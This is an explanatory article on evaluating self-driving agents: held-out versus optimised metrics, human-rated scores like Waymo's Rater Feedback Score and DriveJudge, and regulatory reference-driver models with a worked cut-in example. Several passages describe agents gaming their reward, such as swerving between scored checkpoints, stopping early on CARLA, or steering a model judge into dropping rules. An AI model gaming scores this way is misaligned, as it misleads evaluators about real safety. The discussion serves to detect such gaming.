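| Metric | Group | Imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
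| PDMS | Optimised | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| EPDMS | Related | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Comfort including recent motion | Related | 0.983 | 0.977 |
| Direction compliance | Held-out | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Lane keeping | Held-out | 0.860 | 0.802 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | Held-out | 0.50 | 1.69 |
| Movement of points when smoothed (m) | Held-out | 0.105 | 0.288 |
| Largest gap between plan and driven path (m) | Held-out | 0.575 | 0.893 |

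EPDMS rose less than half as much as PDMS, and its gain is weak confirmation because the two scores share several parts. All five held-out metrics got worse, but these are not five independent failures, since a jerky plan is also harder for the controller to follow.

The comparison should be between versions of one model family that differ as little as possible apart from the optimisation. ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD both have a direction compliance of 0.982 after reinforcement learning, but ReCogDrive's fell to that level while NoRD's rose to it. Comparing only the final versions would miss this difference and make the two models look like equally good examples of training on PDMS.

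Each change needs a confidence interval, and scenes from the same drive shouldn't count as independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues therefore also resampled whole drives. For ReCogDrive-2B, this gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.050 for the gain in PDMS and −0.017 to −0.006 for the change in direction compliance. Resampling individual scenes gave a narrower interval for direction compliance, about −0.012 to −0.009, which overstates the certainty of the result. The evaluator also needs to allow for the number of metrics. With 20 held-out metrics and a 5% threshold, about one would appear to change by chance.

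Reporting the components helps to explain a gain. NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.091 because it drove more safely, even though its planned paths became 0.66 metres shorter on average. PDMS gives no credit for progress in a scene where the car causes a serious collision or leaves the road, and the share of scenes in which NoRD avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. In the scenes where it avoided both, average progress hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

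Finally, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with another controller or in closed loop. ReCogDrive-2B's gain reversed with playback and disappeared in the two-stage test. The evaluator can fairly conclude that reinforcement learning improved what PDMS measures when the agent drives with NAVSIM's controller, and made the agent worse at keeping to its lane and its side of the road. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that the agent became a better driver.

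### When a held-out metric measures the wrong thing

A metric kept out of training can still measure something unimportant. Passengers might never feel heading jitter, and a lower lane-keeping score might even reflect better driving. EPDMS lowers a car's score if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for about two seconds outside intersections, so an agent that moves over to give a cyclist more room could fail this check.

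The evaluator can reduce this problem by writing down what harm each held-out metric is meant to detect before seeing any results. There is a strong reason to measure direction compliance, because driving against the traffic can lead to a head-on collision. The case for measuring jitter is weaker and depends on the controller. It also helps to decide in advance how large a change would matter. The rise in Plan-R1's jerk was statistically reliable, but probably too small to affect which version to use.

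If a metric gets worse, the evaluator should look at the scenes that caused the drop. Suppose the lane-keeping score fell by 6 points, and most of the new failures came from the car leaving a generous gap as it passed parked vans. The metric would then need a better definition, and the agent might not need to change. If the car had instead wandered on an empty road, the drop would reflect a real fault in the agent.

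Naming the metrics in advance makes it harder for someone who dislikes an agent to keep adding diagnostics until one declines, and harder for the agent's developer to dismiss every decline as unimportant.

### Published metrics and private tests

Once the definition of a held-out metric is public, developers can train on it. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a metric for whether an agent follows its navigation command, and also trains its own agent on that metric. *Hydra-MDP++* likewise extended the benchmark score with new metrics, and EPDMS later built on this work. Yang and colleagues list EPDMS among the scores that developers now use as rewards.

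A metric is therefore held out only for a particular agent. Direction compliance was held out for ReCogDrive, whose reward was PDMS, but an agent trained on EPDMS would be optimised for it. The evaluator has to list the held-out metrics separately for each agent and add new ones as developers adopt the old ones for training.

Training on a metric that was previously held out can still benefit road users. For example, agents might learn to keep to the correct side of the road because a score now includes direction. But the metric can no longer provide independent evidence about those agents. Evaluators can make it easier to replace the metric by storing every agent's plans and driven paths. They can then compute a new metric for older agents without running them again, as Zhu and colleagues did when they applied EPDMS to existing plans. This doesn't work for closed-loop questions that the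 stored runs didn't test.

Another option is a private test server, where the organisers run submitted agents on scenes that nobody outside has seen and return only the results. This prevents developers from training on the test scenes, but not from optimising a public scoring formula. CARLA's leaderboard had secret routes, but participants still worked out that stopping early raised their Driving Score. To prevent this, the organisers would also have to keep some metrics private.

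Repeated submissions also leak information. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of half a point. The best one will score about 0.9 points above the average, and the developer may mistake this for progress. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, report rounded scores, and use a separate set of scenes for the final ranking.

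However, outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret metric, and NAVSIM's faulty traffic-light data shows how easily a reasonable check can go wrong. Secrecy also prevents developers from investigating their failures, as Jaeger and colleagues found when two versions of their agent scored very differently on CARLA's secret routes. A workable compromise is to keep a set of scenes and metrics private for a fixed period, then publish it along with all the results and replace it with a new one. Researchers could then check the old rankings for errors, and developers could train on the retired metrics without weakening the next test.

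## Checking a score against human judgement of driving

A held-out metric can still penalise good driving, such as moving over for a cyclist, so evaluators have to test the metric against other evidence of which driving is good. They can compare its scores with closed-loop results, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* did for PDMS, but closed-loop scores also have debatable rules and weights. They can also ask people to judge the driving.

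### Two tests for a metric

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of a metric against human judgement. In the first, people watch clips and say whether the driving was reasonable. A good metric should give the reasonable clips higher scores. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three reasonable clips score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two unreasonable ones score 0.8 and 0.3. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5.

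The share of correct verdicts is easier to understand but can mislead. In the test set that Sun and colleagues used, 76.7% of the clips show reasonable driving, so a metric that passes every clip is right 76.7% of the time. When the language model GPT-5.4 was asked to score the clips directly, it was also right on 76.7% of them with a pass mark of 0.7, but its AUC was 0.49.

The second test uses pairs of paths for the same scene. People choose the better path, and the evaluator counts how often the metric gives that path the higher score. Random guessing would match people's choice half the time.

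Both tests assume that people agree reasonably well. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise acceptable driving actions, three annotators listed every acceptable combination of speed and lane choice in 1,768 scenes. All three lists were identical in 78.5% of scenes, which is a strict criterion because a single extra action counts as disagreement. Agreement was lower for hazards on the road, where slowing down in lane, steering around and stopping may all be sensible. A metric whose score differs from one annotator's judgement in such a scene isn't necessarily wrong.

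### How Waymo's Rater Feedback Score works

The Rater Feedback Score builds human judgement into the metric itself. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which contains 4,021 recorded scenes of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, including a falling scooter and a flock of birds on the road. Rule-based scores such as PDMS are hard to apply to these scenes because they need the exact position and movement of every obstacle.

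For each validation and test scene, trained raters find the moment when the car must make an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to about a dozen varied ones. The raters pick three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

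The score then compares the agent's plan with each rated path at 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the plan may be up to 1 metre to the side of the rated path and 4 metres ahead or behind. At 5 seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These limits apply at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 m/s. If $\Delta$ is the plan's distance from a path with rating $s$, and $\tau$ is the limit in the same direction, the plan earns

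$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Inside the zone, $d$ is at most 1 and the plan gets the full rating. At twice the permitted distance, it gets a tenth of that rating. The score is the average of the best results among the three paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

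Suppose an agent has to pass a parked van, and all three rated paths start at 6.2 m/s. At that speed the limits are three quarters of their full size, which gives 0.75 metres sideways and 3 metres along the path at 3 seconds, and 1.35 and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. The agent starts well but then slows down, and at 5 seconds it is 8.1 metres behind the best path, which is rated 10. So $d = 8.1/5.4 = 1.5$, and the agent scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 3.2$ for that path.

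| Rated path | Rating | $d$ at 3 s | Points at 3 s | $d$ at 5 s | Points at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes smoothly | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Passes after needless braking | 8 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Reacts late and passes too close | 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The plan's best result is 10 at 3 seconds, where it gets credit for the first path, and 6.4 at 5 seconds, where it gets credit for the second. Its score is the average of the two, 8.2.

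Published descriptions of the score differ on one step. Waymo's takes the best result over all three paths, while *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving agent, uses the rating of the closest path. If a plan lies within the zones of two paths, one rated 9 and a slightly closer one rated 5, it scores 9 by Waymo's description and 5 by *NTR*'s. Evaluators should therefore use the same scoring code for every agent.

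### What the ratings leave out

The floor of 4 gives a path nobody rated the same score as a terrible one. In one of Waymo's examples, all three rated paths turn left, the agent turns right, and it scores 4. An agent that found a good solution the raters hadn't considered would also score 4. The floor also makes averages look better than they are, since an agent that scores 10 in two thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 8.

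Because of the tolerance zones, a plan that would cause a collision can still earn full marks. At 40 km/h, a plan can be 0.9 metres to the side of a path rated 10 and still earn full marks at 3 seconds. If the rated path passes a cyclist with 0.8 metres to spare, a plan 0.9 metres closer to the cyclist would hit them. The published rules also deduct little for safety faults. A path with one safety fault can keep 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Evaluators who use this score should therefore check for collisions separately wherever the positions of other road users are available.

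Xu and colleagues found that, among 19 submissions to Waymo's 2025 competition, agents with lower displacement error had only a mild tendency to earn higher Rater Feedback Scores. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM had a larger error than many, but its score of 7.74 was near the top. These results show that the two metrics measure different things, but not which one is closer to human judgement.

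That would require raters to judge the agents' own plans, and Waymo's validation didn't include this. The researchers instead improved a model in three steps that ought to help in rare situations, such as giving it more cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They also showed examples in which the score looked sensible. Both checks are encouraging, but the rise in score is weak evidence, since displacement error might have improved too.

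Recorded driving doesn't get a perfect score. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded paths averaged 8.13 on the validation scenes and that its agent scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning. These similar scores don't mean that the agent drove as well as a person, because the recordings include some of Waymo's automated driving and the test covers only one five-second plan per scene.

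### Human drivers who lose points for good driving

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, on the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings. These drivers averaged 0.90 out of 1 on the test scenes. They almost never failed the main safety checks, but scored only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping. In the low-scoring scenes the researchers examined, drivers were often moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down for a good reason.

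They turned such scenes into 5,730 pairs, each with the human's path and an alternative from a fixed collection. In the first group, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the second, the human made less progress than the alternative, and both paths were otherwise perfect. One of the researchers chose the better path in each of the 1,166 test pairs.

The annotator preferred the human's path in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs (92%), but only 304 of the 503 progress pairs (60%). So human caution was often sensible, but in two fifths of the progress pairs the annotator would rather have gone faster. EPDMS gave the preferred path the higher score in 41.4% of all pairs, which is worse than guessing. Song and colleagues had looked for scenes where they expected EPDMS to fail, so this result doesn't mean that it is usually wrong in ordinary traffic.

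The failures come from the weights, since lane keeping makes up 2 of the 16 parts of the weighted average and progress makes up 5. Suppose a human moves over to pass a van, failing the lane-keeping check but scoring 0.95 on progress, while the alternative stays in lane and scores 0.70 on progress. If everything else is perfect, the human scores $(5 + 4.75 + 0 + 4)/16 = 0.86$ and the alternative scores $(5 + 3.5 + 2 + 4)/16 = 0.91$. The human would have to be more than 0.4 ahead on progress to get the higher score.

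But the official EPDMS ignores a check if the human driver failed it completely, and the formula in *DriveCritic* leaves out this exemption. With the exemption, both paths would pass lane keeping and the human's path would score higher, 0.98 to 0.91. The low agreement on lane keeping is therefore partly due to the missing exemption. The exemption doesn't help when the human driver is cautious, because a driver who slows down usually still has a progress score above zero.

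Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to choose between the paths. Its inputs were the camera images, a top-down map with each path drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. Its choice matched the annotator's in 76.0% of the test pairs. Always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator's choice in 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The model's choice changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

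Song and colleagues also assumed that the human was right in much of the training data. They labelled the human's path as better in every lane-keeping pair without looking at the pair, and had GPT-5 label the progress pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82% of the progress pairs in the test set. A model trained this way might learn to recognise human-looking paths rather than good driving. Pairs in which both paths come from agents would test this better.

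### Letting a model choose which rules apply

DriveJudge combines a vision-language model with fixed rules. The model receives four video frames, each with a camera view and a top-down map, with the planned path drawn on both. It labels each of seven checks "Useful" or "Questionable". The checks cover lane keeping, driving direction, staying on the road, time to collision, collisions, progress and comfort. The model is instructed to judge only whether a check makes sense in the scene, not whether the car passes it. Ordinary code then computes the checks from the positions of the car, the lanes and other road users.

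This division of labour makes sense because vision-language models are poor at judging distances, while fixed code can't determine why a car has left its lane. If a construction zone blocks the road and the car moves into the opposite lane, the model can switch off the lane-keeping and driving-direction checks. In one such example, DriveJudge scored the driving 1.00, while EPDMS penalised it heavily.

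To train and test the model, Sun and colleagues searched a large collection of human driving for moments that scored badly under the rules. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in context. This produced 33,577 two-second clips, 15.3% of which showed unreasonable driving. The researchers kept 1,083 clips for testing, 23.3% of which showed unreasonable driving.

The training label for each check came from the annotators' verdicts. A check was labelled irrelevant if the annotators called the driving reasonable but it scored below a threshold on that check, and relevant otherwise. A second round of training used pairs from *DriveCritic* and rewarded the model when the resulting score favoured the preferred path.

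| Judge | Trained on the clip labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | No | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring clips directly | No | 0.57 |
| DriveJudge-2B before training | No | 0.56 |
| Image classifier | Yes | 0.58 |
| Vision-language model, scoring clips directly | Yes | 0.69 |
| DriveJudge-2B | Yes | 0.78 |
| DriveJudge-8B | Yes | 0.79 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the larger model is only slightly better. DriveJudge is clearly the best judge in this comparison. Fixed rules also seem to help, since DriveJudge-2B did better than a trained model that scored clips directly. But before training, choosing rules with a vision-language model was no better than using all of them. The improvement depends on thousands of labels of the same kind as those in the test.

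### Whether good driving elsewhere can outweigh a collision

The main formula in *DriveJudge* is a weighted average of the selected checks. If the method used only this formula, a car could hit someone and still score well. With seven equally weighted checks, a car that failed only the collision check would score $6/7 = 0.86$.

The paper's appendix gives the full formula, which prevents this. The checks for collisions, staying on the road and driving direction multiply the score, as in EPDMS:

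$$S = \prod_{m\,\in\,\text{multiplied}}\left(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\right)\times\frac{\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{averaged}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{averaged}} g_m w_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the result of check $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the model selects the check and 0 otherwise. If the model selects the collision check and the car fails it completely, the first part is zero, so the total is also zero.

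However, if the model doesn't select the collision check, that check's factor becomes 1 and a collision has no effect on that part of the score. According to the instructions, collisions are always critical, but the method allows all 128 combinations of the seven checks, including those without the collision check. The training data can even lead the model to drop this check, because the procedure marked it as irrelevant when annotators called a clip reasonable but faulty data made the car appear to hit something.

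Dropping the check may be right in that clip, but keeping it on permanently and having a person review suspected false alarms would be safer. DriveJudge also lacks the traffic-light check that EPDMS has, so no combination of its seven checks would directly detect a car running a red light, which is one of its own examples of unreasonable driving.

### How far the results can be trusted

Every clip in the test comes from human driving that scored badly under the rules, but most of these drivers were behaving reasonably, so most of the clips are false alarms. The test includes little ordinary driving, where EPDMS may match human judgement much more often. An AUC of 0.58 shows that EPDMS sorts difficult cases poorly, but it may be better at telling good driving from bad in general. The clips also include no driving by agents, which may fail in ways that human drivers don't.

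DriveJudge had an advantage over EPDMS because it learned from labels made in the same way as the test labels. If the annotators shared a habit, such as being lenient about cutting corners, DriveJudge could learn it and score higher as a result. A fairer test would use new annotators and recordings from another source.

The results on pairs of paths have a different problem. Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs from *DriveCritic* because they considered them ambiguous, for instance when one car crept forward and the other stood still. The original set also had exactly 304 progress pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower human, so these may be the pairs that were removed. The match could be a coincidence, but another figure supports the link. Displacement error always favours the human's path, because the human's own error is zero, and it agreed with the annotator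 in 70.53% of the remaining 862 pairs. That is 608 pairs, exactly the number of lane-keeping pairs in which the annotator preferred the human.

If the removed pairs are the same ones, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress pair, and EPDMS would get all of these right by rewarding progress. Its agreement rose from 41.4% to 56.5%, although the number of pairs it got right hardly changed, from about 483 to 487. DriveJudge-8B was right in 82.8% of the remaining pairs, well above the 70.5% for always choosing the human. But this version of the test may no longer measure whether a judge recognises when slowing down is sensible.

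It is also unclear how the labels were made. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-4 labelled the pairs and people checked the labels. Song and colleagues write that one of them labelled the whole test set by hand, and that GPT-5 labelled only part of the training set. In either case, nobody measured whether a second person would have chosen the same labels.

DriveJudge makes less difference when it is used to compare agents. Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both DriveJudge and EPDMS, and only one of the 28 pairs changed order, by a margin of 0.001. All eight planners scored higher under DriveJudge, and the best score rose from 0.865 to 0.924. The researchers suggest that EPDMS underestimates current planners, but switching off a failed check cannot lower a score, so some rise was likely even if the planners had no good reason to break the rule.

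DriveJudge also hasn't been tested in closed loop, and agreement with people may not carry over to that setting. *Comfortably Stuck* gives an example from Bench2Drive, whose comfort limits come from studies of what people notice in a moving car. In closed-loop tests, the comfort score depended mostly on details of the code, such as how it divided the drive into segments.

A stronger study would include both ordinary and difficult scenes and have several people judge the agents' actual plans without knowing who or what produced them. The evaluator could then report both how often the metric agrees with people and how often people agree with each other.

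### Training on human judgement

Developers already train agents on the Rater Feedback Score. Rowe and colleagues used it as a reward on fewer than 500 rated scenes. This raised their agent's test score from 7.91 to 7.99, and the agent won first place in Waymo's 2025 competition. Because the agent was trained to raise this score, the increase is weak evidence that it drives better. Differences between agents can be even smaller. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) compares published results that include scores of 7.84 and 7.856.

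*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways an agent could exploit the score. Only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds count, so a plan could swerve at 4 seconds without losing points. An agent could also learn to match whichever path with a fairly high rating is easiest to follow. During training, the researchers therefore checked the plan at every second and replaced the best match with a weighted sum over all rated paths, in which higher ratings count for much more. With ratings of 10, 8 and 5, one possible setting gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. An agent that matched only the second path would then earn about 1 point instead of 8. The researchers still used the standard score for their final results.

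Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward too. This could teach agents to leave their lane when there is a good reason, which a fixed rule discourages. But an agent could also learn to produce plans that make the model switch off rules. The planned path is part of the model's input when it chooses the checks, so it might treat a decisive move into the oncoming lane as a justified detour. Two agents in the same scene may also be scored on different checks, which makes their scores hard to compare.

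Choosing the checks before showing the model any path would give every agent the same rules, but the model could then no longer distinguish a brief detour from staying in the oncoming lane too long. Developers who train on such a judge should at least keep a separate group of human raters for the final test. Otherwise they may not notice when agents find plans that the judge overrates, as happened with TOAD's rating networks.

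### Resembling human drivers and driving well

Some benchmarks measure whether an agent drives like a human, which isn't the same as driving the way people want. The best known is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users. Each model simulates a scene 32 times. For nine features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, the benchmark uses the simulations to estimate how likely the recorded driver's behaviour was. If the recorded speed falls in a range that contains 20% of the simulated speeds, that moment counts as 0.2. A weighted average gives the final score.

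This suits its original purpose of populating simulations with realistic traffic. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* shows that it works less well for judging a driving agent. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, and an agent scores higher on both by matching the recording. In 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of recorded paths appeared to include a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Most of these were probably errors in the data, but an agent still scores higher for reproducing them.

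Cornelisse then built an ideal driver that followed the recorded paths exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the competition's leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because her scenes came from the training data, and scores vary between sets of scenes. The direction of the result is still informative, because removing apparent mistakes from otherwise identical driving should never make an agent look worse.

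The score also doesn't account for how often a car crashes within one simulation. On a set of scenes without apparent collisions, an exact copy of the recorded driving scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single simulation hardly changed it.

Even with perfect data, a close copy of human driving would include habits that people dislike in other drivers. The annotators for *DriveJudge* called 15.3% of the selected human clips unreasonable, and the single annotator for *DriveCritic* often preferred a faster path than the human driver's. These were difficult scenes, so the shares would be different in ordinary traffic, but they show that people can disapprove of driving that closely matches a human's.

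Human-likeness still matters because other road users need to predict what a car will do. A car that waits for a much larger gap than any human would, or brakes where nobody expects it, may confuse the driver behind even if it breaks no rule. Cornelisse therefore recommends measuring human-likeness separately from safety, with more attention to timing and to how cars yield and accept gaps. An agent could then gain credit for merging the way people do without gaining any for a human-like crash rate.

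## Deciding what standard of safety people expect

Agreement with human raters can show that a metric ranks drives sensibly, but it can't show how good an agent must be before it drives on public roads. Whoever sets that standard has to decide whose expectations count and which human driver the agent should match.

### Whose expectations count

Passengers want to arrive soon, while people on the street want the car to leave them time and room. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car averaging 40 km/h takes 15 minutes, three more than a car averaging 50 km/h. But a car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h has 36% less kinetic energy than it would at 50 km/h. Drivers stuck behind the slower car may also want it to go faster. One response described in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, warned that people might drive more aggressively around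 automated cars that seem too cautious.

Regulators have to write rules for situations where road users want different things. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and, in some cases, change lanes. In the text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, a car making an ordinary lane change must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², unless local traffic rules are more specific. This protects the approaching driver, but in dense traffic the car may wait a long time for a gap, annoying its passengers and the driver behind.

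Obeying the law and avoiding harm can conflict too. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Waymo and three universities, cites a Californian regulation that allows for this. Manufacturers must certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary to make the car's occupants or other road users safer.

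An average over all road users can hide harm to one group. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers may mask important differences. Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists are injured in a city each year, and automated cars change these figures to 40 and 30. Injuries fall by 30% overall, but injuries to cyclists rise by 50%. These cars would probably violate one of the UK's draft principles, which is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

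### The average driver and the careful one

In a 2022 report on British law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed three possible standards for automated cars: safer overall than the average driver, as safe as a careful and competent driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much further the standard should go.

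The average crash rate for human drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose these drivers do 5% of all driving and crash ten times as often as attentive drivers. The average crash rate is then $0.95 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45$ times the attentive rate. An agent 20% safer than average would still crash 1.16 times as often as an attentive driver, so anyone who drives attentively would be worse off letting it drive.

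The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the standard for human drivers in British law.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. Among other things, they require cars to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, take particular care around vulnerable people and respond safely to emergency services. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

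The draft doesn't set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. *Automated vehicles* explains that too few automated cars will be driving in Great Britain in the near future to show whether they meet one. Crash records also vary in quality between areas, and the results would be known only after the cars were on the road. These are good reasons not to use a crash target to decide whether a car is allowed on the road, but they don't rule out checking later whether it meets one.

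Without a numerical safety standard, evaluators need a description of careful and competent driving that they can test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding lane-keeping systems to the standard of a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework into a list of behaviours for automated cars. Both give assessors behaviour to observe, although an examiner may not see how a car handles rare emergencies.

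### The new UN regulation

A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

Under one of these agreements, the rules are still a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

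The draft requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In session reports included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an official explains that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once it is in use.

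In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance that would let manufacturers apply the standard through either a reference driver or a list of behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Two manufacturers could then use quite different evidence to show that they meet the same standard.

The experts also discussed whether animals should count as road users. An organisation called Sentient Futures had proposed including them, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision. The draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, so a car has to take account of animals whether or not the definition includes them.

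### How a reference driver judges a cut-in

A reference driver, which is a model of a competent human driver, makes the standard precise enough to simulate. The evaluator puts the model in a traffic scene and checks whether it crashes. If it doesn't, a crash in that scene counts as preventable, and the agent should avoid it too. Regulation 157 describes two such models and gives the values needed to calculate what they would do.

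Suppose an agent is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway. In the next lane, 22.5 metres ahead, a car moving forward at a steady 15 m/s starts to drift sideways into the agent's lane at 1.5 m/s. Each car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and starts in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second until the agent brakes.

The simpler model reacts after a fixed delay. It treats sideways movement of up to 37.5 cm from the lane centre as normal wandering. The other car passes this limit after 0.25 seconds, when the gap is 20 metres. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time-to-collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds, which it is here.

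Braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5.54 metres during this time and by another 3.93 metres before the agent's speed falls to that of the other car. To avoid a collision, the model therefore needs a gap of

$$10 \times 1.15 + 5.54 + 3.93 = 20.97 \text{ metres}$$

when the other car passes the limit. The gap is only 20 metres, so the model hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable. The regulation permits slightly harder braking once the two cars are fully in line, but this would not prevent the crash here.

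The Fuzzy Safety Model was developed to represent a driver who anticipates danger. It compares the time until the cars would overlap sideways, $1.7/1.5 = 1.1$ seconds, with the time the agent needs to get completely past the other car, $(22.5 + 4.5 + 4.5)/10 = 3.15$ seconds, plus a margin of 0.1 seconds. Because the cars would overlap before the agent got past, the model detects a possible collision as soon as the other car starts to move over, rather than only once it has left a fixed zone.

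It then chooses how hard to brake from two values between 0 and 1. PFS is high if the agent would have too little room should the other car brake hard, and CFS is high if a collision is already close. The deceleration in m/s² is

$$b = \begin{cases} 4 + 2\,\text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0 \\ 4\,\text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0 \end{cases}$$

At these speeds, CFS is 0 when the gap is at least 20 metres and rises to 1 as the gap shrinks to 15.8 metres. At the initial gap of 22.5 metres, CFS is 0 and PFS is 1, so the model calls for braking at 4 m/s². Braking starts after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, when the gap is 15 metres. Even if braking never exceeded 4 m/s², it would use only 14.1 of those 15 metres, so the crash counts as preventable.

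The main text of the regulation has its own rule for cut-ins. It applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres inside the agent's lane. The system must avoid a collision if the TTC at that moment is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 = \frac{10}{12} + 0.35 = 1.18 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. This allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s². The other car reaches this point after 0.77 seconds, when the TTC is 1.48 seconds. Its sideways movement has also been visible for longer than the required 0.72 seconds, so the system must avoid the crash.

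| Rule | Start of braking after the other car begins to move over | Strongest braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-delay model | 1.40 s | 7.6 m/s² | Unpreventable |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | Preventable |
| Rule in the main text | 1.12 s | 6 m/s² | Agent must avoid the crash |

If the agent crashed here, its developer could use the fixed-delay model to argue that a careful driver would have crashed too. Under the other two rules, the crash would count as a failure. UNECE presents the models as guidance and expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that a human driver could not.

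### Comparing reference drivers with real people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which human drivers in the United States had narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed each scene from video and other recordings, then replaced the human's braking with each model's response. With no response at all, 24 of the scenes would have ended in a crash.

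The fixed-delay model braked in 34 scenes. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and the median difference across all 34 was half a second later. It crashed in three scenes where the other car had moved across quickly, which left less time to respond after the fixed delay. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 scenes, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

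On balance, the researchers believe their human drivers were closer to average, or even slightly worse, than to careful and competent. Two thirds were under 35, and the original study mostly detected near-crashes by sudden braking or swerving, so it may have missed drivers who slowed down early. However, the researchers also excluded distracted drivers, which made the sample more careful. If their overall assessment is right, a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people, which makes the fixed-delay model look worse. With 38 scenes of a single type, the results don't show how either model would do in other situations.

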